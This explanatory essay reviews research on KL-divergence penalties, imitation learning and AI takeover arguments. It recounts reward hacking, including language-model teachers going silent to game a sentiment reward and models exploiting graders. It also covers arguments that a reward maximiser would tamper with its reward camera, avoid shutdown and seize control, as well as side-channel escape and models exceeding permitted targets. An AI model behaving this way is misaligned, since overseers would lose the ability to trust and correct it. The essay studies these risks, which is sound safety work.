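Cutting-edge language models no longer always have a penalty of this kind, although Cohen and colleagues write that they all do. *DAPO* (2025) drops it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the omission common practice and reports no over-optimisation as a result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but finds that a weak one, or none, can work better for mathematics. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) points out that even without the penalty, training algorithms usually limit how far a single update can move the model. That limits the model's distance from its previous version, not from the original predictor.

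### Ten nats on the coast road

A small divergence from agent to mentor would keep very unlikely events unlikely, but developers can't penalise that divergence directly because they have only an imitation of the mentor's policy. Training the imitator makes the divergence from mentor to imitator small, and the penalty makes the divergence from agent to imitator small, but neither limits the divergence from agent to mentor. In the earlier river example, an agent that copied the imitator exactly would have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the mentor.

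A Bayesian imitator has to assign some probability to such behaviour, because it can't know what the mentor would do in a new situation. Suppose a coast road opens on day 500. Under model A, which is correct, the mentor will take it one day in ten. Under model B, which has a weight of 1 in 10,000, the mentor will take it every day from then on. The two models make the same predictions for all earlier days, so no evidence has counted against B.

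Suppose a faulty reward makes the coast road look best every day, and the agent has a divergence budget of 10 nats for the rest of its life. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.) The table shows how much divergence results from taking the coast road every day.

| Days in a row on the coast road | Divergence from the Bayesian imitator, in nats | Divergence from the mentor, in nats |
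|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 2,303 |

The budget would run out after four days if it were measured against the mentor, but it never runs out when measured against the imitator. This is because the imitator used as the base policy here, unlike the one described earlier, counts the agent's own actions as evidence, just as a language model continues a text in the style in which it began. After the agent has taken the coast road for about a week, nearly all the weight is on model B, and further trips use almost none of the budget. Over 1,000 days the agent uses an average of less than 0.01 nats a day, which looks like very close imitation.

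An agent that sampled from the imitator would start a permanent habit of this kind only about one time in 10,000, but the reward maximiser searches for one.

### The failure theorem

The main theorem covers a single unbroken history in which the mentor took the first k actions. The base policy ξ is a Bayes mixture over all computable policies, with weights that halve for each additional bit of program length. The agent maximises a computable utility U between 0 and 1, such as its rescaled total reward up to step m. A budget limits the total divergence of its actions from ξ up to step m, measured under the observations that make this divergence largest.

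Let E be an event that happens now for the first time, such as the first snowfall of the driver's life. For any value v below the best attainable, Theorem 1 implies that there is a policy with a value above v whose divergence from ξ, in bits, is less than

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises something, ξ(h) is the mixture's probability for the history so far, and d is a constant. One bit is about 0.69 nats. (The theorem as printed gives a slightly looser limit.)

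The proof uses the kind of altered model that makes the pessimistic agents safe. For every policy in the mixture, there is another that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with a value above v and follows it. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, these altered policies have at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and no observation before E can reduce that share. Once E happens, ξ therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under the high-value policy, so the divergence between the two is at most Δ bits. If Δ is 100, the divergence is at most about 69 nats, or an average of 0.00007 nats per step over a million steps.

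The term K(v · ξ(h)) is included because the search needs a way to determine when to stop. Cohen and colleagues find it the hardest term to interpret. Adjusting the value v can make the product v · ξ(h) a simple number, though this may reduce utility.

The theorem shows only that a high-value policy fits within the budget. To conclude that the agent is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues also assume that every near-optimal policy is unacceptable, for example because the agent can secure maximal reward permanently only by taking control of how people reward it. The best policy within the budget is then unacceptable too, and an agent capable enough to find it would follow it. If harmless policies could earn nearly as much, the theorem would not show that the agent prefers a harmful one.

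More data from the mentor doesn't solve the problem, since k doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by using up simple events, and this happens extraordinarily slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The arrival of a round-numbered step is one such simple event. After a billion steps, for example, step 10¹⁰ is still to come, and its number takes few bits to specify. The agent can imitate until then and keep its whole budget for afterwards.

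Changing the measure of distance doesn't help either. With a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities, only reward-optimal actions gain probability, even if the base policy copies the mentor perfectly.

No real predictor includes every computable policy among its hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealisation as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure of the ideal predictor is a reason to worry about real predictors that come closer to it. How closely a trained network resembles that ideal is an empirical question.

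### A teacher who says nothing

Their experiment used a version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, that was trained only to predict text. The model generated a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher. After each student reply, DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The reward is plausible because good teaching may well produce cheerful replies, but a teacher who cared only about getting them would teach badly.

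A constant penalty per token proved hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy with enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never started learning. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network that limits the total divergence in each episode, and raised the limit gradually during training. Three agents had a final limit of 20 nats and four had 10 nats. One of the four earned much less reward than the others, so they excluded it from the analysis.

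The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Blank turns take very few tokens, so many of these rewards fit into one episode. The agents used much of their budget in the first few turns, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns, which also used budget only once. The agents with 10 nats couldn't make the conversation completely silent, but they used nearly all of their budget to move towards it.

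A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if its probability under the base model is about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues guess, without measuring it, that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were further from human conversation than from the base model. The training data probably include broken transcripts, so the base model's prediction of silence may have been partly correct.

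GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | First one "better" | First one more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agents still gave empty responses about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. Developers who watch only the average divergence per token would miss this.

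The experiment supports the claim that a reward maximiser can switch a predictor to simple, non-human behaviour with only a small divergence penalty. It doesn't show that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, because silence would be simple under any reward. The episodes also restarted, so the agents could practise using their divergence budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an agent would do if it met a new event in a single history without restarts.

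### Distance without direction

Later experiments find similar weaknesses in the penalty, though none appears to test the theorem itself. In *ARMOR* (2026), the penalty didn't keep training both stable and improving, even though the base policy was the best model so far. The paper's explanation is that, as with the coast road, a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the base policy already gives them some probability. A stronger penalty can also limit what a model learns from training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model without any safeguard exploited its grader 49.8 per cent of the time. A strong enough penalty suppressed this, but accuracy then stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds a comparable trade-off and attributes it to the penalty controlling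 how far a model moves but not in which direction.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that when an automatic check accepts some wrong answers along with correct ones, no method that relies on the training record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted answers would leave the entire record unchanged, but an update that reduces wrong answers under one labelling reduces correct answers under the other. A KL penalty adds no information about which labelling is true. The paper's method has someone audit a sample of the accepted answers.

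Dandapanthula and colleagues also use outside judgement, concentrating it on outputs that training might come to favour. In their simplified model, if there are 100 kinds of bad output with a combined probability of 0.001, about 1,900 expert labels on such outputs are enough to correct the reward with 99 per cent probability, while almost 50,000 labels on ordinary outputs are not.

A different failure depends on how large the reward's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are too common, some policies earn unlimited reward under a KL penalty while doing no more good than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty increases the real benefit without limit. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't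 need enormous errors, since its utility never exceeds 1.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replaced the KL penalty with a method that steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the model changes the reward a lot. Such peaks are often errors. The method outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments, but they don't show that it avoids errors that form a broad plateau.

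### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but using the cautious imitator described earlier as the base policy. A Bayesian base policy rules out an action only when it assigns high probability to the mentor not taking it. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model in its top set, so it also rules out actions the mentor might never take.

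Let i be this imitator's policy and p the mentor's. As long as the mentor's true policy is in the top set, i(a | h) is never greater than p(a | h). Reducing the probabilities in the second place of a KL divergence can only increase it, so

KL(π ‖ i) ≥ KL(π ‖ p)

for every policy π. An agent within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the mentor, with no allowance for imperfect imitation. As before, a small enough α makes it very likely that the true policy stays in the top set. This guarantee assumes evidence from the mentor, so the agent's own actions must not count as evidence, or a few days on the coast road could push the true model out of the top set.

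On the coast road, with α = 0.00001, both models are in the top set. The lower of their two probabilities for the coast road is 0.1, so each trip uses 2.3 nats and the budget allows four trips. The lower probability for the main road is zero, because under model B the mentor never takes it. The agent therefore can't take the familiar main road until it has asked the mentor. If the mentor takes the main road, model B's weight falls to zero and the agent can resume its work.

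In the worst case, the imitator assigns zero probability to every action, so the agent must be able to decline to act, ideally by deferring to a mentor. Assigning zero utility to any history that breaks off would encourage the agent to act whenever its budget allows. The earlier bound on the imitator's queries still applies, but someone must remain available to answer them.

Nobody has tested the repair, because it needs a workable approximation of the top set and none exists yet. Cohen and colleagues call for a major industry effort to build one. They also accept that a limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour will hold back performance, and hope for results that are "decently" superhuman but not catastrophic.

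*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that does run on existing models. It assumes that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it and computes the output's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it abstains. Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third often inserts a hidden flaw. If the flawed output has probability 0.2 under that model and 0.001 under each of the others, the algorithm accepts it only 1.5 per cent of the times it is drawn.

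For any definition of "unsafe", the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance across the s safest models. The main weakness is that the algorithm will abstain most of the time when the models give the same text very different probabilities, which even harmless language models often do. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so small risks can build up over a long history.

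### Normal ends by abnormal means

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter saw no clear reason why staying close to an imitator should be more limiting than learning from rewards. The commenter argued that an agent that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it as well. Another replied that rewards can be extrapolated further than behaviour. A person can sensibly reward an AI for winning a chess game, arriving safely or curing malaria, even if the AI took steps the person would never have taken. On this view, AIs could reach normal ends by many abnormal means, which the penalty would rule out.

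The objection is a serious problem for the repair. Suppose the mentor is a strong chess player, and a better plan requires 40 moves that the mentor would each make with probability 0.01. Following the plan requires a divergence of 184 nats from the mentor. A limit that allows this would also allow the agent to bring about, with certainty, an event that the mentor would cause with probability 10⁻⁸⁰. A chess program can do little harm with such freedom, but an agent searching for a malaria cure might do much more.

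Extending a reward to strange methods is also risky because a reward for the result may not count damage done on the way. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, retells a thought experiment about a device that makes chosen outcomes happen. Its owner wants it to get an elderly mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building. The post suggests that training methods which make only small changes to a model's behaviour make such solutions less likely, although people really want small changes in outcomes.

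A commenter there doubted that the penalty has much effect on long-term plans. The penalty keeps sentences natural, but a model can still write many well-formed paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking. In the discussion of Cohen and colleagues, someone else suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the text would have to look normal as well as each word. They expected a penalty based on the true mentor's policy to work at every scale automatically, but developers don't have that policy.

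## The case that imitation is safer than reward maximisation

Keeping a reward maximiser close to an imitator makes sense only if the imitator is safer. Two papers in *AI Magazine* argue that it is. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would probably take control of its own rewards, with disastrous consequences for people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a sufficiently capable imitator of people probably wouldn't. Both arguments concern very advanced systems and rest on premises that a reader can accept or reject individually.

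### The number on the box

The 2022 argument is about a reward maximiser whose designers have already specified the reward perfectly, so the usual advice for fixing misbehaviour, to specify the reward better, does not apply. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts with no model of the world and must learn which actions raise the number.

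Two models fit every reward so far. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, reward equals the number the camera records. The models' predictions differ only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a sheet of paper with a "1" written on it. An agent that believed the distal model would try to improve the world, while one that believed the proximal model would try to control the camera.

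If the agent holds the paper up to the camera, its reward depends on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No such test can refute the proximal model, because every reward arrives through the camera. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to.

The argument has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
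2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth its price.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some course of action would give it secure control of its reward, which in practice means taking over the world.
6. It would probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

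If all six hold, the agent probably tests the models, adopts the proximal one and takes over.

A rough calculation shows how the premises about testing work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step and gives the proximal model a probability of 1 in 1,000. If that model is right, controlling the camera would raise the reward to 1 per step. Over a million steps, testing the model is worth about 0.001 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400, which easily justifies giving up ten steps' reward to do it. For an agent that cares only about the next five steps, the test is worth 0.002. Premise 3 excludes a bias that Cohen illustrates with a chess program, for which "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a model with a planet, a computer and a way to tamper with it. If the odds against the more complex model were a billion to one, testing it would be worth only 0.0004 over a million steps, assuming the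 same rewards.

The agent has to take over because if it merely overwrote the memory cell that stores its reward, people would notice and switch it off. Even in full control, it could use more resources. A comet might strike the camera, and a defence that cut the risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million would be worth building. That would take energy, some of which people need to grow food. Cohen doubts that other reward maximisers could stop the agent, since the most capable agent could offer each of them maximal reward forever in return for not interfering.

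### Ways out of the premises

Several agents described earlier are relevant to the premises. An asymptotically optimal agent tries everything, so it would eventually hold up the paper, whatever the consequences. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would not, because some plausible model always predicts that an untried experiment will end badly. Cohen has designed an agent for which premise 2 fails, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

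Another of Cohen's designs targets premise 5. An operator sits in a sealed room with the agent, which can only display text and maximises only the rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent might manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would gain no reward by planning for anything after that. The seal must prevent the agent from acting outside the room or delaying the end of the episode.

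Training the agent to ignore tampered rewards is less promising. Suppose the designers hold up the paper themselves and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count". The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button", which still fits all the evidence. Enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like someone to investigate this. Everitt and Hutter had earlier used causal diagrams to look for designs that remove the incentive to tamper (*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

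### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The main criticism is that rewarding an agent during training need not make it seek reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would meet this definition if it reliably gave up the pizza to get the reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, so the agent may end up caring about pizza instead. According to a later note, the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly according to the rewards its actions earn.

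Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game, the agent has to learn what counts as success from some observation, such as the score, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

A critic in an online discussion compared the agent to a monk. The monk can work out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, yet avoids them because they would change what the monk cares about. An agent could likewise use the score to learn how to play and still refuse to cheat. Cohen answered that an agent's deeper motives don't matter if it pursues whatever it learns will bring reward. This answer doesn't cover an agent like the monk. But such an agent isn't necessarily safe either. As Turner notes in an essay, it might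 want control of the reward button to stop people from changing its values.

Human evolution seems to support the critics, since natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, but few people make that their aim. Cohen attributes this to the slowness of evolution, which can test traits only in actual lives and so has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. By contrast, a reinforcement learner with a model of the world could train on imagined situations before meeting them.

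Cohen's reply is most convincing for an agent that meets new tasks and keeps receiving rewards after its release. If rewards stop when training ends, nothing corrects an agent that has learned some other goal. The argument also needs all six of its premises to hold. If each had an independent probability of 90 per cent, the probability of all six holding would be 53 per cent, which is still an alarming risk but far from a proof.

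### Hard to tell from a person

The argument for imitators is shorter:

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people with such control would cause human extinction or allow it.
3. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be easy to tell from any person.
4. An advanced imitator is likely to be hard to tell from a person, because its training aims at exactly that.

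It follows that an advanced imitator very likely wouldn't do both.

The argument is appealing largely because an imitator behaves more like a person as it improves, while a reward maximiser finds more effective ways to get reward, including ways its designers would hate. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts disaster from an imitator has to justify every step in their account of how it would happen. They reject six such accounts, most of which involve a hidden subroutine taking over. The next section examines these accounts.

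The conclusion does not imply that imitators are safe in general. An accurate imitator might still commit fraud, start a war or rule a country as a tyrant, since people have done all of these. It might also kill a great many people without controlling anyone.

There is also a gap between the third and fourth premises. Suppose an imitator tries to seize power in one in a million episodes and behaves like a person in the rest. A judge who reads 1,000 episodes has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing an attempt. The imitator is easy to tell from a person once it has seized power, but by then it is too late to stop it. Ordinary predictive training does little to correct such a rare fault, as with the earlier imitator that occasionally drove into the river.

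### What the theorems on mentors contribute

The theorems about the imitator that asks for help address this gap. As long as the mentor's true policy stays in the imitator's top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor does, so events that are sufficiently unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely. This condition is more precise than "imitates well", and it would rule out the one-in-a-million attempt if the mentor would never make it.

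However, human history provides far too little evidence to complete the argument. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and none has taken control of humanity. If each had the same independent chance of doing so, we could be 95 per cent confident that this chance was below about 3 in 100 billion. But in the earlier example with 1,000 steps and a prior weight of 0.01, Theorem 5 gave no protection unless the mentor's probability was below about e^(−1.7 million).

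The theorems also don't show that the mentor is safe. For that, the argument still relies on its first two premises, which are about people. The theorems don't cover an ordinary neural network that learns to predict human text, because it has no top set and doesn't ask for help when its best explanations disagree.

### Power that nobody has held

Grilo (2024) shared the manuscript on the Effective Altruism Forum, and it soon met an objection that applies even if the imitation is perfect. Perhaps no one has taken control of humanity only because no one has been able to. If so, history offers no evidence of what people would do with overwhelming power, and an accurate imitator that gained such power might use it as badly as they would.

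A defender replied that an imitator also copies people's limited ambitions. Someone who receives $10 million will usually invest it and live comfortably, with little desire to take risks for $10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would not be behaving like them. The critic was unconvinced, and would have been surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people wanted the $10 trillion if they could take it and keep it. In the critic's view, imitators are safe mainly because they are weak, and weakness is a poor safeguard in the long run.

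The critic is right about the first premise, since nobody's restraint has faced such a test. The second premise is stronger. A tyrant still has a family and usually wants subjects and admirers, so extinction would defeat the purpose of ruling. The argument is therefore more reassuring about extinction than about tyranny.

An imitator that asks for help would probably ask if it had unprecedented power, because its models of the mentor would have little evidence about how the mentor would act in that situation. The actual mentor would then decide, so the imitator would not have to guess, but a person would still be in charge of power that no person has held before.

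### Many fast copies

Even a perfect imitator could cause catastrophes more often than its mentor, because a company can run it on thousands of computers, perhaps much faster than a person works. Suppose a mentor has a one in a billion chance per year of doing something catastrophic. A million copies running at 100 times human speed would do 100 million years of work in one calendar year. If their choices were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10 per cent a year.

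Copies of one mentor probably wouldn't act independently. They would share the mentor's weaknesses, so an argument that corrupted one might corrupt all of them. The manuscript's defender hoped that many imitators would keep one another in check, as people do. That seems plausible for imitators of people with different interests, but copies of a single person might cooperate more easily.

Copies also make it harder to satisfy the fairness assumption behind the theorems about events. A client who would wait a day for the mentor's reply may behave differently towards something that answers a thousand clients at once. The mentor has no run to compare with that of the whole population of copies, because the mentor could never have done all that work.

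An imitator's abilities may also grow while its motives stay human. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, warns that AI systems combining human-like drives with superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. Running many copies of an imitator at high speed could produce this combination, even if no copy ever had an idea its mentor couldn't have had.

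### An imitated researcher

People build reward maximisers, so an accurate imitator of an AI researcher might build one too. This would be ordinary behaviour for the mentor, so a theorem showing that events rare under the mentor stay rare under the imitator gives no protection against it. Fast imitators could build such a dangerous agent sooner than people would, even if none of the imitators tried to take control.

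Laws could partly address this problem. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether policymakers could write laws that prevent anyone from deploying such advanced reinforcement learners. Cohen and Hutter want to restrict long-term planning agents without restricting imitators as heavily. An imitator of a law-abiding researcher would presumably obey such laws about as often as the researcher does. But inspectors who can keep up with a human laboratory may not keep up with one that works 100 times as fast.

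### No better than the mentor

An imitator that has to match its mentor can't be expected to find a cure that the mentor would never find. Cohen still prefers an outcome where everyone "just sticks with imitation learning". The pessimistic agents are for developers who won't accept the limits of imitation.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed, lies between imitation and maximisation. A quantiliser acts as a person does in, for example, the best 1 per cent of their attempts by some measure of success. This makes any outcome at most 100 times as likely as it would be with the person, so a one in a billion chance becomes at most one in ten million. Cohen thinks that even a quantiliser that imitates the best trillionth of attempts would be very useful, and would be unlikely to take over the world if it started from an exact copy of human behaviour.

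Quantilisation can fail in much the same way as the divergence penalty if the imitator is not an exact copy. If an uncertain imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to plans that no person would follow, a one-in-a-trillion quantiliser can choose freely among those plans and effectively becomes a maximiser. Cohen suggests starting instead from the imitator that asks for help.

Another objection is that an imitator may stop learning. People who work on a hard problem for months come to understand things they didn't at the start. A network with fixed parameters can adapt to the text it is given, but it may not be able to copy the way people learn over months.

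In an online discussion of whether imitation could support an ambitious safety plan, one participant used the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose an imitator studies the full record of AlphaZero's progress from novice to grandmaster, at a rating of about 2,500. The participant was sure that the imitator couldn't then continue to 3,500 without further training. The other side agreed about present methods, but expected that a future imitator could, given a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero needed.

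If designers add a separate learning process to an imitator, the safety argument no longer covers the whole system. For example, a Pac-Man player that imitates people who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if designers then train it with reinforcement learning to raise its score.

In principle, an imitator can learn without a second objective. A mentor's policy in a general environment depends on the whole history, so it includes how the mentor improves with experience. An accurate imitator would improve in the same way. The imitator that asks for help also keeps updating on the mentor's answers. Building a practical imitator that copies a person's learning over months or years remains an unsolved problem.

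### Models trained both ways

Neither argument fits the leading language models of 2026 neatly, because developers train them first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. The argument for imitators applies to the first stage. The second stage can make a model often behave in ways that people rarely do, so its training no longer supports the premise that it is hard to tell from a person.

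The argument about reward also applies only partly. Developers train the models in separate episodes and generally stop giving them rewards on release, so a released model has little opportunity to experiment with the source of its reward. Developers also rely heavily on policy-gradient methods, the kind Turner's essay addresses. Cohen expects agents that receive no rewards after release to be of limited use for some tasks, so developers may have a reason to keep giving them.

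According to Cohen, an agent that plans for long-term reward would avoid anything that might get it switched off until it could take control. The small-scale cheating that developers already see doesn't quite match this prediction of the 2022 argument. When a model exploits a faulty grader, it shows that training can reward the wrong behaviour, but this is weak evidence about whether a more capable model would plan a takeover.

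Misbehaviour can also fall sharply from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Neither model is a pure imitator, so a system can improve greatly on one kind of misbehaviour without giving up reinforcement learning.

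The test doesn't show which training stage causes misbehaviour, because it doesn't compare an imitator with a reward maximiser of equal ability. Researchers could give the same tasks to a model before and after reinforcement learning, but the earlier version would usually be less capable. If that version can't find a way past its permitted target, it will look well behaved whatever its training taught it.

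## Could something inside an imitator take over?

Training rewards an imitator only for predicting human actions accurately. But predicting people is hard, and the program that does it best might contain a process with its own goal. Such a process could predict well while this served its goal, and then stop. Alignment researchers call it a mesa-optimiser, and they call the problem of preventing one "inner alignment".

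Cohen and Hutter examine six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction, most of which involve something inside the imitator taking over. The arguments come mainly from informal writing, and not everyone who made them believes them. Paul Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will build, and Gwern Branwen thinks his scenario is only plausible enough to discuss. The forum replies to the manuscript described earlier are about unprecedented power and continued learning, so most of the counterarguments below come from older exchanges.

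### Planning inside a predictor

In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, need a goal, though people who propose them often suppose otherwise. He reasons that an oracle has to choose which information to acquire and which problem-solving strategies to use, and that it needs the goal of answering to make those choices.

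Cohen and Hutter restate this as an argument about imitators. A good predictor of human actions must direct its attention, so part of it, the "subagent", pursues accurate prediction as a goal. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity and its resources, so the subagent would seize control to predict better.

One weakness is that the subagent's goal is short-term. It needs one good prediction, and nothing that happens afterwards matters to it. The main rebuttal is that the subagent would have no evidence that its choices affect the outside world. It has never seen them affect anything beyond the computation that produces the prediction, so a model in which they affect only that computation explains all its experience. A model in which they also change the state of a computer on Earth, and through it the world, is more complicated.

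To choose between actions, the subagent has to predict what would happen if it took each of them. Physics alone doesn't settle which part of the world its choice corresponds to, so the wider model has to specify that link. A defender of the argument could answer that this needs no extra description, because a predictor of people already contains a great deal of information about Earth, including its computers. But that information covers only what actually happens to a computer. If the link took 50 bits to describe, the wider model would start with about a million-billionth of the narrow model's weight, and no observation would raise that fraction.

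This rebuttal is convincing for a predictor that computes an answer and stops. It also fits the earlier argument about reward maximisers, in which testing an unlikely model of the world was worthwhile only over a long horizon. The rebuttal is weaker if designers let the predictor browse the web or run other programs before it answers, because its choices then have visible effects outside the computation.

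Yudkowsky also points out in his essay that no computer is physically sealed, since even a spinning hard drive slightly moves nearby objects. Cohen and Hutter accept that such side channels may exist, but argue that a subagent with no idea that it can affect the outside world has no reason to look for one. A commenter on michaelcohen's 2021 post noted that asking a mentor for help gives no protection against this kind of attack, and suggested homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

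Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that if a program can simulate a person who reasons from ends to means, then something inside the program can reason this way. That part of the program might conclude that the best way to reach its ends is to control people.

The rebuttal is that a planning routine does nothing by itself. It needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and something else must carry out the plan. Suppose an imitator simulates a manager deciding which emails to send to get some computers built. The routine returns a list of emails, but nobody builds a computer until something sends them. Finishing the calculation would carry out the plan only if the available actions consisted of writing values into the imitator's own memory, and a simulation of human planning doesn't need such actions.

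So a planning ability isn't dangerous in itself. A more serious possibility is that the predictor infers a person's goal, then uses its own planning ability to predict the person's next step. Because an imitator acts on its predictions, it could then carry out a plan that no person would have thought of. But whenever such a plan differs from what the person did, the prediction is wrong and training corrects it. The remaining danger is a difference that appears only in situations the training data don't cover.

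### Is optimal behaviour simpler than human behaviour?

David Krueger raised a similar concern in 2019 in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a flexible learner biased toward simple explanations should model their decisions as the result of a planning process. But it probably won't find exactly the right process. For example, it may infer a planner that looks ahead without limit when the person plans only a limited time ahead. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters, since small mistakes may be harmless and designers may be able to exclude planners from the class of models.

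Cohen's first response, in *Just Imitate Humans?*, was that human-like planning towards roughly human-like goals doesn't resemble taking over the world. Krueger then explained that the concern was superhuman planning, which is probably simpler to describe than human planning with all its limits. Cohen and Hutter answer this version of the concern.

Suppose the program for an unlimited planner is 10 bits shorter than the program for a human one, so it starts with about 1,000 times the weight. If each decision that reveals a person's limits halves the unlimited planner's relative weight, ten such decisions cancel its advantage, and forty leave odds of about a billion to one against it. People reveal their limits all the time, and the records contain no one who took over the world to make sure of finishing a task. A system capable of taking over should also be able to notice this evidence.

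A model that plans like a person in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones could survive longer. Cohen and Hutter find such a model oddly cumbersome. They also doubt that anyone could build a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

Krueger called the elimination argument very good, but was thinking of a neural network, not a Bayesian predictor. Networks often seem to learn abruptly. A network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning, and there would be a dangerous period in between. If developers finish training the network before they release it, that period will probably be over by then. But an agent that learns in a single unbroken history acts during that period. The imitator that asks for help would be safe at that stage only if its top set already included a sufficiently human-like planner.

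Another commenter suggested training a second network to tell the imitator from the person. Such a network should easily detect an imitator that takes over a laboratory by force, but a subtler plan might be visible only in the imitator's internal states. Krueger doubted that any imitator would be good enough to pass such a test in the coming decades.

### Playing a character

A different argument comes from a short story Branwen published in 2022. In the story, an imitator of human text comes to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then predicts that such a story continues with the AI taking control and wiping out humanity.

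An imitator has little reason to reach this conclusion on its own, because the better explanation of its training data is that people on Earth wrote it. The exception is a text that openly begins such a story. Someone could arrange this deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, a program that gave a language model destructive goals. Even then, Cohen and Hutter argue, the imitator would be predicting a human author. An author can write that a character took over the world without knowing how to do it, so connecting the author's keyboard to the internet would not make the character's plan work.

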